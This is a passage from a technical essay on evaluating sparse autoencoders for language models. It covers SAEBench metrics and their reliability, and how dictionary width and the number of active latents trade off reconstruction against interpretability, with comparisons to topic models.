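The score depends on the explainer as well as the latent, so a latent that people would recognise immediately can score badly if the explainer describes it poorly. Paulo and Belrose also object to assuming that a latent's meaning must fit in a sentence. In their view, a latent is interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that don't, whether or not the person can explain how. The topic-model tests take the same approach, since people can spot a topic's intruder without naming the topic.

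Human intruder scores correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores on the 105 latents that people judged. This is a concern for SAEBench, which uses detection. Fuzzing may match human scores better because it tests which tokens matter, while a detection judge can be right about a whole text for the wrong reason. Errors in the human scores lower both correlations.

Lau and colleagues found that automatic scores for topic models agreed with human judgments much better when averaged over a whole model than for individual topics. SAEBench averages its scores over 1,000 latents, so the same could be true for SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose compared automatic scores with human judgments only for individual latents.

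They also offer a score that takes less compute and needs neither a description nor a large language model as judge. A small model turns each text into a vector, and the score measures whether texts that activate the latent lie closer to one another than to texts that don't. The first version had a correlation of only 0.48 with human intruder scores. After they trained a small embedding model for the task, the correlation rose to 0.78, about the same as for an intruder test with a language model as judge.

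### The choice of test texts

If none of the ten random texts in the SAEBench test activates the latent, a judge who ignored the description and always answered "no" would get 10 of 14 right, a score of 0.71. A score of 0.84 is therefore only about 44 percent of the way from 0.71 to a perfect score.

The floor can also shift between SAEs. In an SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 160, the average latent fires on 1 percent of tokens. If those tokens were scattered at random, 72 percent of 128-token texts would contain at least one. Real latents tend to fire in clusters, so the true figure is probably lower, but for frequent latents, many of the "random" texts may be active ones. This could explain part of a change in score between two values of L0.

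Random texts are also too easy to rule out. Gao and colleagues describe a feature from Bills and colleagues that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" gets a high score even though the feature is inactive for most uses of the word. The description has perfect recall, because it covers every text that activates the feature, but poor precision, because it also covers many that don't.

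With SAEBench's proportions, the judge would correctly mark all four active texts. If none of the ten random texts contained "stop", the description would score 14 out of 14. If four of the ten contained phrases such as "bus stop", the judge would get those wrong and the score would fall to 10 out of 14, or 0.71, the same as always answering "no".

Gao and colleagues warn that this failure gets worse in larger SAEs, because their latents are sparser and more specific. Random texts are less likely to contain near misses for a very specific latent, so they are less likely to expose a description that is too broad. An automated score may therefore rise with width partly because the test gets easier.

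Researchers have since changed the tests in two ways:

- *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses four active and four inactive texts and takes the harmonic mean of the share of active texts matched and the share of inactive texts rejected. Always answering "no" now scores zero.
- *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up to 50 harder inactive texts, in which a latent with a similar direction fires. These are more likely to include the "bus stop" cases. It also samples active texts from all four quarters of the activation range.

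Gao and colleagues used simple patterns of tokens, with wildcards, as explanations because measuring the precision of English descriptions took too much computation. To build a pattern, an algorithm finds the shortest stretch of text that still activates the latent at half strength or more, then checks which tokens it can replace without losing the activation. One latent's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so the latent was nearly always active where the pattern matched, but the pattern missed almost half of the activations. Such patterns can't express themes like sadness or legal argument, so this method favours latents tied to particular words.

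Scores from different papers are hard to compare because scoring involves so many choices. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in automated scores to choices in the scoring pipeline. Comparisons between SAEs are more reliable when one team scores all of them in the same way.

### The SAEBench suite

SAEBench makes that kind of comparison possible. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven architectures on middle layers of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs had three widths, from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and L0 from 20 to 1,000. All were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain differences in score. The wider SAEs used more computing power, and some may have needed more training.

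The table describes all of the suite's eight metrics except loss recovered. The figures come from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which ran several of the tests five times each on one 65,000-latent SAE for Gemma-2-2B.

| Metric | What it measures | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | How well a description predicts when a latent is active | 0.839 | 0.016 |
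| Sparse probing | Whether one latent can identify a labelled concept, such as a profession | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact about a city or person and leave others alone | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off ten latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off 50 latents harms the classifier for one category and spares the rest | 0.094 | 0.083 |
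| Feature absorption | How far other latents have taken over a word's first letter from the main latent for it | Not audited | Not audited |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge but keeps other knowledge | Not audited | Not audited |

Several of these tests start from a concept that people have already labelled and look for latents that match it. For images, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matches latents to labelled attributes, then checks the match with pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute. Such tests don't depend on a language model's descriptions, but they cover only labelled concepts.

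### How reliable are the scores?

For the automated interpretability score, the standard deviation over Chanin's five runs was 0.004. The SAE was the same each time, so all of this variation is noise from the choice of latents and from the language models. To compare two SAEs with one run each, Chanin calculates the smallest reliable difference as

$$t_{0.025,\,4}\times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

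where $s$ is the standard deviation. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy, and $t_{0.025,4}$, about 2.78, allows for the fact that five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. The result is 0.016, so a difference between scores of 0.84 and 0.85 could easily be chance.

That is precise enough for comparing very different SAEs. Researchers more often compare similar ones, and the score did badly when Chanin tested it on these. He trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, in which nested groups of latents each learn to reconstruct the input. The variants differed only in the number of groups. He trained each variant three times from different random starting points and scored ten snapshots from each run. Only seven of 34 metrics varied more between variants than chance would explain, and the automated interpretability score was not among them. Four of the seven measured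 reconstruction.

Researchers can therefore measure fit much more precisely than interpretability. If a small gain in fit came with a small loss of interpretability, a typical experiment would detect only the gain, so similar automated interpretability scores across similar SAEs are weak evidence against a tradeoff.

Two of the other metrics, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, have worse problems. When Chanin switched off 500 latents, scores on both fell during training, as if training had made the SAEs worse. On synthetic data, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin advises against using either metric. He could not use the synthetic data to check the automated interpretability score against known concepts, because that score needs real text and the synthetic activations don't come from any.

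### What the tests leave out

The automated score is based on a thousand latents, about 1.5 percent of a 65,000-latent SAE, and SAEBench excludes latents that never fire. A random sample is fine for estimating average interpretability, but the average may not be what matters. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that a simple average barely penalises an SAE for having a few uninterpretable latents that fire very often.

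A dictionary's average interpretability score can depend on whether latents are weighted by how often they fire. Suppose 990 latents score 0.9 and each fires on 0.1 percent of tokens, while ten latents score 0.6 and each fires on 30 percent. The simple average is 0.897. Weighting each latent by how often it fires, an option that Smith and colleagues explored, gives 0.67, because about three of the four latents active on a typical token come from the group of ten. The simple average would be more useful to a researcher browsing the dictionary, while one who wants to explain a particular output would need the weighted average.

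The test can also miss absorption. If a latent for mammals never fires on pigs, the test reveals the gap only when one of the ten random texts mentions pigs, and even then the gap causes only one wrong answer.

In the topic intrusion test, people judged whether a model had assigned sensible topics to a document. Neither the intruder test nor the automated score measures the equivalent for an SAE. In a similar test for SAEs, a judge might read a passage and descriptions of four latents, three active on the passage and one inactive, and pick the one that doesn't belong. This would check whether the active latents together give a sensible description of the passage.

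Gao and colleagues came closer to testing a whole dictionary. They replaced the latents' real activity with activity predicted from token patterns, then measured how well GPT-2 still worked with the reconstruction. This penalises a pattern for missing real activity as well as for predicting activity that doesn't occur. The patterns explained more of GPT-2's performance than pairs of adjacent words alone could. Paulo and Belrose tried to do this with written descriptions and report mostly negative results.

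The largest difference from topic models is that the intruder test and the automated score both examine when a latent fires, which depends on its encoder. In word intrusion, people read a list of words drawn from what the topic contributes to a document, which corresponds to an SAE's decoder. Chanin showed the consequence by shuffling the decoder of a 16,000-latent SAE, so that each latent fired on the same texts as before but added another latent's direction. The automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. When he instead used a random encoder with almost the same L0, the automated score fell to 0.694, close to the score for always answering "no". However, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports random baselines that nearly match trained SAEs.

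Gao and colleagues measured how latents affect GPT-2's output by switching off one latent at a time and recording how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. The changes were as concentrated as if only 10 to 14 percent of the scores had changed, compared with about 60 percent when they switched off a single number in the activation vector. A narrow effect is easier to inspect than a broad one, but it may still be unrelated to the latent's description.

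## Do wider dictionaries repeat the topic-count result?

An SAE's width corresponds to K, the number of topics in a topic model. When Chang and colleagues raised K from 50 to 150, likelihood improved for all three kinds of topic model, but people tended to find fewer intruders, which suggests the topics were harder to understand. Wider SAEs also reconstruct activations better, but their individual latents seem at least as easy to describe as those of narrow SAEs. However, latents for general concepts become less reliable as width grows.

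### How much width improves fit

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for reconstruction error to TopK SAEs trained on GPT-4. With $n$ for the width and $k$ for the number of active latents, it is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

An SAE that always returned the average activation would have an error of 1. With 32 active latents, the formula gives an error of 0.59 for 4,096 latents and 0.45 for 65,536, so making the SAE sixteen times as wide removes about a quarter of the error. With 16 million latents, the error is 0.30. The formula's last term, about 0.20 here, does not depend on width. Gao and colleagues suggest it may come from noise or from some other structure in the activations.

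### SAEBench from 4,000 to 65,000 latents

Karvonen and colleagues measured how width affects both fit and interpretability. At each width, they averaged each score over their own Gemma-2-2B SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. They also tested SAEs with widths from 16,000 to 1 million from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

| Measure | Seven architectures, 4,000 to 65,000 latents | Gemma Scope, 16,000 to 1 million latents |
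|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Generally improves | Improves |
| Automated interpretability | Generally improves | Improves |
| Feature absorption | Worsens, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs | Worsens |
| Spurious correlation removal | Worsens for most, generally improves for Matryoshka SAEs | Worsens |

The automated interpretability score rises with width, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the 2009 study. This is unlikely to be noise, because it happens in both sets of SAEs, and Gemma Scope covers three layers in each of two language models. A more plausible explanation is the bias that Gao and colleagues warned about, in which overly broad descriptions become a worse problem as latents get more specific.

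The absorption test extends the "starts with S" example to every letter. A simple classifier again finds the letter's direction in the activations, and the researchers identify the SAE's main latents for that letter. If the main latents supply less of this direction than the activation contains, the score for that word is

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\text{amount from other latents}}{\text{amount from other latents} + \text{amount from main latents}}$$

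Suppose the activation for "short" contains 10 units of the S direction. The main latents supply 2 of them and other latents supply 6, so the score is 6/8, or 0.75. If the main latents supply all 10, the score is 0. The SAE's overall score is the average over words.

The test counts more than one main latent for a letter if each added latent clearly improves detection of that letter. An SAE that splits "starts with S" between two good latents therefore gets no penalty, which suggests that the trend with width reflects real gaps in the main latents. The scores do include every other active latent whose direction overlaps even slightly with the letter's, so chance overlaps could inflate them. These overlaps probably don't explain the trend, because the number of active latents depends on L0, not width. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also describes absorption increasing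 with width, with average rates of up to about 0.35.

Spurious correlation removal begins with a classifier trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, which learns to rely on gender as well as profession. The experimenter switches off 20 latents related to gender, then tests the classifier on biographies with every combination of gender and profession. The score is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy afterwards} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{accuracy of a classifier trained on profession alone} - \text{accuracy before}}$$

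If accuracy rises from 60 to 69 percent, and a classifier trained on profession alone reaches 90 percent, the score is 9/30, or 0.3.

Switching off 20 latents affects 0.5 percent of a 4,000-latent SAE but only 0.03 percent of a 65,000-latent one, so wide SAEs might do worse simply because a smaller share of their latents is switched off. Karvonen and colleagues checked this by switching off between 5 and 500 latents. Most architectures still did worse with 65,000 latents than with 16,000. ReLU SAEs did better with 65,000, but they had the lowest scores.

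This measure deserves less weight than absorption because Chanin advises against using it. The absorption result is also limited, because it comes from only one kind of concept, the first letters of words. Both measures depend on the language model representing the chosen concepts well. On the smaller Pythia-160M, scores based on labelled concepts followed substantially different patterns.

### Did the wide SAEs have enough training?

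Karvonen and colleagues trained all their own SAEs on the same 500 million tokens. At an L0 of 100, the average latent is active about 12 million times in a 4,096-latent SAE, but only about 760,000 times in an SAE with 65,536 latents. For GPT-2, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grows roughly as width to the power 0.6. On that basis, the widest SAEs would need about five times as much data as the narrowest to be equally well trained.

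The shortfall may not matter much. Karvonen and colleagues tested 16,000-latent SAEs at several points during training and found that most of the improvement in many scores came within the first 50 million tokens. If the same power law holds for Gemma-2-2B, a 65,000-latent SAE would reach that stage at about 115 million tokens, well within the 500 million. But scores kept improving slowly after that stage, and small numerical gains may correspond to larger changes in quality.

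More training might not reduce absorption either. ReLU SAEs had relatively little absorption in the first release of the benchmark, but more than any other architecture after Karvonen and colleagues improved the training method. The researchers think the earlier SAEs scored well because many of their latents were dead, meaning they never fired. An SAE with many dead latents is in effect narrower than its nominal width, so this result fits the trend in the table.

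### Earlier tests of dictionary size

Huben and colleagues had already compared dictionary sizes in 2023, using Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They scored each latent automatically by correlating its real activity with the activity that a language model predicted from a description of the latent. The average score was similar across dictionary sizes, even for dictionaries with fewer latents than the activation has dimensions. Since the smaller dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately, Huben and colleagues concluded that larger ones could explain more of the activations with equally interpretable latents.

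Huben and colleagues used dictionaries with up to eight times as many latents as the activation had dimensions, or about 4,000 for this model. The SAEBench range begins at about that width, so a flat score in one study does not conflict with a rising score in the other. They also held the sparsity penalty constant rather than L0, so L0 may have changed along with width.

Gao and colleagues used patterns of tokens to explain the latents of GPT-2 SAEs. The patterns generally worked best for SAEs with many latents, few of them active at once. SAEs with 2,048 latents and 512 active were also easy to explain, but this was because many of their latents fired so often that predicting their activity was trivial.

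Gao and colleagues tested whole dictionaries by rebuilding activations from token patterns, and GPT-2 worked better when the SAE was wider. This is evidence that a wide dictionary is not always harder to understand as a whole, although wide SAEs may have more of the word-specific latents that suit such patterns.

Another test measured how well the best single latent could identify each of 61 labelled concepts. Wider SAEs generally did better here too. That is surprising if wide SAEs lose their general latents, but a wider SAE also has more latents to choose from, which makes a good match more likely.

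### Feature splitting

As an SAE gets wider, several narrow latents may replace a broad one, which researchers call feature splitting. Dorrell cites an example from Bricken and colleagues involving base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A small SAE had one latent for base64, while a larger one had separate base64 latents for digits, letters and ASCII text. Huben and colleagues found a similar division among apostrophes, with one latent responding to the apostrophe in words like "I'll" and "they'll" and another to the one in "don't" and "won't".

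*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with punctuation. Suppose a narrow SAE has one latent for punctuation, and a wider SAE replaces it with latents for commas, periods and question marks. "Commas" is at least as easy to describe as "punctuation", so the average automated interpretability score stays the same or rises. But no latent represents punctuation in general. If the three marks were equally common, any one latent would detect only a third of the punctuation, and a researcher would have to find all three to switch the concept off.

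The general concept is still in the reconstruction, because every comma is a punctuation mark and each narrow latent's direction includes the general concept. But it no longer appears as a separate unit that a person can label.

Absorption is a partial version of the same process, in which the general latent remains but stops firing on some cases. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 30 to 10,000 latents on a small language model for children's stories. In the 300-latent SAE, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent for that name fired instead.

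A wider dictionary describes more of what the language model represents, but it also divides some of the old concepts more finely. Bussmann and colleagues cite work by Patrick Leask and colleagues, who found that when they doubled the size of an SAE, about a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts. The rest resembled latents in the smaller SAE but represented the same concepts more sparsely. If an SAE went from 4,096 latents to 8,192, for example, about 2,700 would represent new concepts, and about 5,500 would represent concepts that the original 4,096 had represented.

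Training favors either change if it lowers the loss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a toy distribution on which a dictionary of 1,000 latents with randomly constructed directions has a lower training loss than the best possible dictionary with two latents. Width alone lowers the loss there, even though the latents were not chosen to match concepts.

Splitting also doesn't show that the language model lacks the general concept. Dorrell argues that dictionary learning, which includes SAEs, inevitably splits hierarchies, so it would split "punctuation" even if the model represented it as a unit. A different training objective might reduce splitting. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a penalty when latents with similar directions fire together, to keep each concept in one latent across many inputs. They report less splitting and absorption with reconstruction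 preserved, which suggests that these problems don't have to be as severe in large dictionaries.

Very small dictionaries also have problems. *Med-SegLens* (2026) trained SAEs of three sizes on a network that outlines structures in medical images. The SAEs had 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as the activation had dimensions. The smallest had broad latents that were harder to interpret, as feature hedging would predict. The largest had fragmented concepts and many dead latents. The researchers judged the middle size best, but a preference among three sizes is only weak evidence that interpretability peaks at a certain width.

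### Narrow latents and narrow topics

Splitting produces finer units, much like the fine-grained topics that Chang and colleagues suspected were less useful to people. But a topic's top words are shown without context. A precise topic about property listings stumped most people in the study by Hoyle and colleagues, but they would probably have recognised its theme if they had seen five listings instead of five words.

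Although narrowness can make a topic harder to recognise, it can make a latent easier to recognise. For example, a latent for the apostrophe in "don't" is easy to recognise from marked passages, and easier than a latent for a broad theme that takes many forms.

Interpretability scores also depend on the judge, which for SAEs is usually a language model. Language models know specialist vocabulary that many people do not, so a latent for one kind of chemical notation might score well and still mean nothing to an ordinary reader. If wide SAEs have more latents like this, automated scores will overstate how well people can understand their latents.

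### Topics built from one frozen SAE

The topics that Girrbach and Akata built from SAE latents have word lists, which allows a closer comparison. For each of five text collections, the researchers trained an SAE with 3,072 latents on document embeddings, froze it, and merged latents with similar words into 50, 100, 200, 300 or 500 topics. They fitted the eight neural topic models separately for each number of topics.

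In the intruder test, the language model Phi-4 was given five of a topic's twenty most probable words and one word from another topic, and it picked the word that didn't belong. Random guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time. Phi-4 also rated the coherence of each topic's top twenty words from 0 to 100. The table gives averages over the five collections.

| Model | Intruders found, 50 topics | Intruders found, 500 topics | Rating, 50 topics | Rating, 500 topics |
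|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE topics | 54.3% | 40.5% | 77.3 | 71.2 |
| TSCTM | 44.6% | 21.7% | 69.8 | 17.7 |
| CombinedTM | 40.9% | 31.8% | 70.2 | 50.8 |
| DecTM | 38.9% | 20.4% | 66.5 | 40.3 |
| AVITM | 38.7% | 31.1% | 69.1 | 59.6 |
| FASTopic | 32.3% | 28.1% | 56.1 | 51.3 |
| NSTM | 21.7% | 23.4% | 39.6 | 48.6 |
| Embedded topic model | 21.7% | 19.2% | 28.4 | 15.6 |
| D-VAE | 21.2% | 16.5% | 22.5 | 2.9 |

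For the SAE topics, intruder detection falls each time the number of topics increases, from 54.3 percent with 50 topics to 51.5, 46.6, 43.5 and then 40.5 percent. Seven of the eight other models also do worse with 500 topics than with 50. The exception, NSTM, starts close to chance. On three image collections, where written captions supply the topics' words, intruder detection falls for all nine models. The SAE topics drop from 42.6 to 36.5 percent, while their rating barely changes, from 85.1 to 84.4.

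The comparisons between models are less certain than the trend for the SAE topics. D-VAE scores near chance in this table, although it did well on word intrusion when Hoyle and colleagues tested it with people. The discrepancy could come from differences in data or settings, or from the switch away from human judges.

The SAE and its reconstruction error are the same for 50 topics as for 500, so better fit can't be why coherence falls as the number of topics grows. The 2009 study could not separate the number of topics from fit. The SAE result makes it more plausible that finer topics, not better likelihood, lowered people's scores in that study, at least in comparisons where only the number of topics changed.

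Increasing the number of topics makes the themes finer, but it also reduces how many latents each topic combines, from about 61 on average with 50 topics to about six with 500. Merging many latents may average out errors in their individual word distributions, so topics built from only a few could have messier word lists.

The lists also overlap more. With twenty top words per topic, 500 topics have 10,000 list entries but a vocabulary of only 5,000 words. The number of distinct words is about 28 percent of the number of entries, compared with 73 percent for 50 topics. The average listed word therefore appears on between three and four of the 500 lists, which makes it less distinctive.

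Intruders from closely related topics probably explain little of the decline. If each of 50 topics split into ten, each new topic would have only nine close relatives among the other 499, so an intruder drawn from a random topic would come from one of these nine less than 2 percent of the time.

Girrbach and Akata also tested whether the topics suited the documents. They gave Phi-4 a document and two topics, one active for that document and one inactive, and had it classify each topic as relevant or not. For the SAE topics, accuracy rose from 64.1 percent with 50 topics to 69.4 percent with 500. Most errors were on active topics, which Phi-4 classified as relevant 33.7 percent of the time with 50 topics and 43.7 percent with 500. The finer topics therefore matched individual documents better, although their word lists were less coherent.

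### Single latents and whole dictionaries

When only dictionary width increases, the automated scores for single latents contradict the topic-count result. They stay level in the small dictionaries of Huben and colleagues and rise in SAEBench. Token patterns also explain latents better in wider SAEs. Absorption repeats the topic-count result, since it gets worse with width while fit improves. Spurious correlation removal also gets worse for most architectures, but less reliably.

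One explanation is that these measures concern different things. A dictionary can be hard to use even if each of its latents is easy to describe, because its general latents may have gaps or have split into dozens of narrow ones. This explains most of the SAEBench results, but not the whole-dictionary test of Gao and colleagues, in which wider SAEs did better, or the merged topics, whose word lists got worse as their match to documents improved.

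The dictionary's intended use seems to matter more than whether a test covers one latent or many. Narrow latents help explain exactly what is active in a particular passage, but they make it hard to find one latent that detects every instance of a general concept, such as deception. The cases it misses may belong to other latents with more specific labels.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that wider SAEs have less understandable latents, which the strong form of the tradeoff predicts. It also doesn't rule this out for human readers, because the scores that improve with width come from language models and token patterns. An intruder test with people, on SAEs with different widths but the same L0, would be much closer to the 2009 study.

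## Does allowing more active latents buy fit at the cost of interpretability?

Raising L0 at a fixed width almost automatically improves an SAE's fit. An SAE that may use 64 latents on an input can do nearly everything that one limited to 32 can, and can use the other 32 to reduce the remaining error. For an SAE with 65,536 latents, the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 gives an error of 0.45 with 32 active latents and 0.36 with 128. The formula holds only while few latents are active, because reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the dimension of the activation vector.

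Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that describes data with as many directions as the data has dimensions, approximates the extreme in which everything is active. In SAEBench, where Karvonen and colleagues used it as a baseline, nearly all of PCA's components are active on every input. It reconstructs the data perfectly, but its automated interpretability scores are well below those of SAEs. Better fit therefore probably starts to come with lower interpretability somewhere between an ordinary SAE and that extreme. This baseline doesn't show whether that already happens at the L0 values researchers use, which is the practical question.

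### Word intrusion with sparse word vectors

Before SAEs became popular for language models, researchers gave people the word intrusion test on sparse word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. A researcher can interpret a position in the list by looking at the words with the highest values there, much as they would interpret a topic by looking at its top words.

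Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, turned ordinary word vectors into longer ones that are mostly zeros. They minimised squared error plus an L1 penalty, as SAE training does, but solved for each word's code directly instead of training an encoder. GloVe vectors of 300 numbers became vectors of 3,000, with 91 percent of the entries zero. Three judges then looked for an intruder placed among four top words from one dimension, and found it 57 percent of the time with the original vectors and 71 percent with the sparse ones. (The paper's table lists these figures as accuracy, though its text calls them agreement between the judges, which rose from 70 to 77 percent.) With 100 questions for each kind of vector, the gap is at least two standard errors.

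The sparse vectors also scored 4.2 points higher on average on language tasks, so in this case interpretability did not visibly reduce performance. But the experiment provides little evidence about L0, because a typical sparse GloVe vector has 270 nonzero numbers (9% of 3,000), almost as many as the original. The main change is that each dimension is active for a much smaller share of words.

Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, came closer to a modern SAE. Their autoencoder has 1,000 latents and reconstructs 300-number vectors from GloVe or word2vec, another common method. Each latent's activity $Z_h$ lies between 0 and 1. With the settings they chose, the loss is

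$$\text{mean of } \|\mathbf{x}-\tilde{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 \;+\; \sum_h \max(0,\ \rho_h - 0.15)^2 \;+\; \text{mean of } \sum_h Z_h(1-Z_h)$$

where $\rho_h$ is the average activity of latent $h$ over all words. The middle term penalises a latent if this average rises above 0.15. A latent could satisfy it by being slightly active on every word, and the last term discourages this by pushing activities towards 0 or 1. For example, an activity of 0.5 on each of four words has the same average as activities of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The last term adds 0.25 in the first case and nothing in the second.

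Workers on Mechanical Turk looked for intruders in 300 randomly chosen dimensions out of 1,000. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

| Starting vectors | Unchanged | Method of Faruqui and colleagues | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| word2vec | 26.1% | 41.8% | 74.8% |

The older sparse method and the unchanged vectors both do far worse here than they did in the older method's own study. One likely reason is that Faruqui and colleagues tested only the 25 dimensions with the highest variance in each set of vectors, which may be unusually easy to recognise. SPINE also had an advantage, because Subramanian and colleagues chose its settings using the automatic coherence score that Lau and colleagues had validated for topic models, which measures something close to what the workers then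 tested.

Their search for settings did reveal a tradeoff. The settings with the highest coherence had high reconstruction error, and the resulting vectors did badly on language tasks. The researchers therefore set a maximum error and chose the most coherent settings below it. With those settings, SPINE's vectors beat the unchanged ones in nine of fourteen task comparisons. The largest loss was in judging word similarity, where the score for word2vec fell from 68.4 to 62.8. The search varied the width, the target for average activity and the amount of noise in training, so we can't tell from it how much of the tradeoff came from sparsity.

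### What changes as L0 rises

Karvonen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison for language models. At each width, they varied only the SAEs' target L0, using values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Gao and colleagues varied the number of active latents in SAEs for GPT-2. The table combines results from both studies.

| Measure | Study | Effect of raising L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Karvonen and colleagues | Improves |
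| Automated interpretability | Karvonen and colleagues | Often worsens |
| Feature absorption | Karvonen and colleagues | Improves (less absorption) |
| RAVEL (changing one fact and leaving others alone) | Karvonen and colleagues | Improves, with the best scores above 400 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Karvonen and colleagues | Sometimes best at moderate values |
| Token patterns as explanations of latents | Gao and colleagues | Worsens |
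| GPT-2's performance on activations rebuilt from token patterns | Gao and colleagues | Worsens |
| Best single latent for a labelled concept | Gao and colleagues | Improves, then worsens |
| Narrowness of a latent's effect on the output | Gao and colleagues | Improves, then worsens at 512 |

Low L0 does best on tests of whether someone can describe when a latent fires. Higher L0 does better on absorption and on editing facts, which depend on latents covering their concepts fully and keeping them separate. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that very sparse codes force several concepts into the few latents that can be active, which would make it harder to edit one concept alone. They recommend an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise between the metrics, not because most of them peak there.

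The token-pattern results are the most direct evidence of a tradeoff. GPT-2 performs better on an SAE's ordinary reconstructions when more latents are active, but when Gao and colleagues replaced the latents' real activity with activity predicted from token patterns, it performed better with fewer active latents. The extra fit from more active latents must therefore come largely from activity that simple token patterns can't predict. That activity may still be meaningful, since token patterns can't express broad themes.

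Weak activations may be part of the explanation. Judges in Paulo and Belrose's intruder test had more trouble with them, and a TopK SAE with a larger $k$ keeps more of them. If a higher L0 mostly adds weak activations, latents could become harder to describe even if their directions stayed the same.

### Recommendation models

A similar pattern appears in recommendation models, which predict what a user will want next. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on the 64-number vectors that four such models use to represent users. The data covered groceries, films, music and local businesses.

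The researchers used a version of the automated interpretability score, with the language model Llama-3-8B as both explainer and judge. They tested each latent on ten cases, five where it was strongly active and five where it was inactive, and counted a concept as confidently interpreted if the judge got at least eight right.

As Wang and colleagues raised $k$, the recommendation models generally did better on the reconstructions, but fewer concepts passed the threshold. They think this happens because the code becomes redundant when more latents describe each user, which makes the latents less distinct in meaning. For BPRMF and TiMiRec on the grocery data, however, the number of confident concepts peaked at $k = 8$ and was lower for smaller values. They suspect that with so few active latents, some fire too rarely to interpret. They used $k = 8$ in their main experiments.

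The count is a rough measure because random guessing would get at least eight of ten cases right about 5 percent of the time, or for about 56 of the 1,024 latents. The reported counts at a $k$ of 8 range from 63 to 227. Guessing probably doesn't account for most of the passing latents, because three experts rated 100 of the confident concepts for relevance and gave an average of 3.89 out of 4. But the experts rated only concepts that had already passed, so their ratings don't show whether interpretability changes with $k$.

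### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0, the average number of latents active on an input, has a correct value and isn't a free choice between sparsity and fit. They say the correct value is the average number of concepts present in an input, and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns the wrong latents. Theory already suggests that forced sparsity makes latents mix concepts, and they show how training causes this.

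In the example, concept X occurs alone in 40 percent of inputs, X and Y occur together in another 40 percent, and neither occurs in the rest. Each concept has a strength of 1 when it occurs. The SAE has one latent for each concept, can activate only one latent at a time, and has no offsets.

1. With the correct dictionary, the error is 0 when X is alone. When both are present, the SAE has to leave one out, so the error is 1. The average is 0.4 × 1 = 0.40.
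2. Now tilt the latent for X towards Y, so that it mixes them in proportions of 0.6 and 0.4. When X is alone, the reconstruction contains some unwanted Y, and the error rises to 0.31.
3. When both are present, the tilted latent captures most of both. The error falls from 1 to 0.08.
4. The new average is 0.4 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 0.08, or about 0.15, less than half of what it was.

Even a slight tilt helps. If the latent for X includes a tenth as much of Y as of X, the error rises by 0.01 when X is alone but falls by about 0.20 when both are present. For small tilts, the increase grows with the square of the tilt, while the decrease grows in proportion to the tilt. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to prove that, without offsets, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low, so training that started from the correct dictionary would move away from it.

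The problem is worse than the example shows, because the latent for Y is useless in the mixed solution. If that latent pointed at X and Y together and the other pointed at X alone, the SAE would reconstruct every input perfectly with one active latent, and the best-fitting dictionary would have no separate latent for Y.

A larger experiment used 50 randomly correlated concepts, with 11 present on average. The SAE learned all the concepts correctly with an L0 of 11, but when L0 was 5, every latent mixed concepts together, and the latents for the most common concepts were affected most. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE with the correct directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained at that L0. A researcher who compared the two on a plot of error against L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

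This result is evidence against a tradeoff between fit and interpretability as L0 changes, because going from 5 to 11 active latents improves both the reconstruction and the latents. The tradeoff appears between two dictionaries with the same L0, when that L0 is too low.

### Too many active latents

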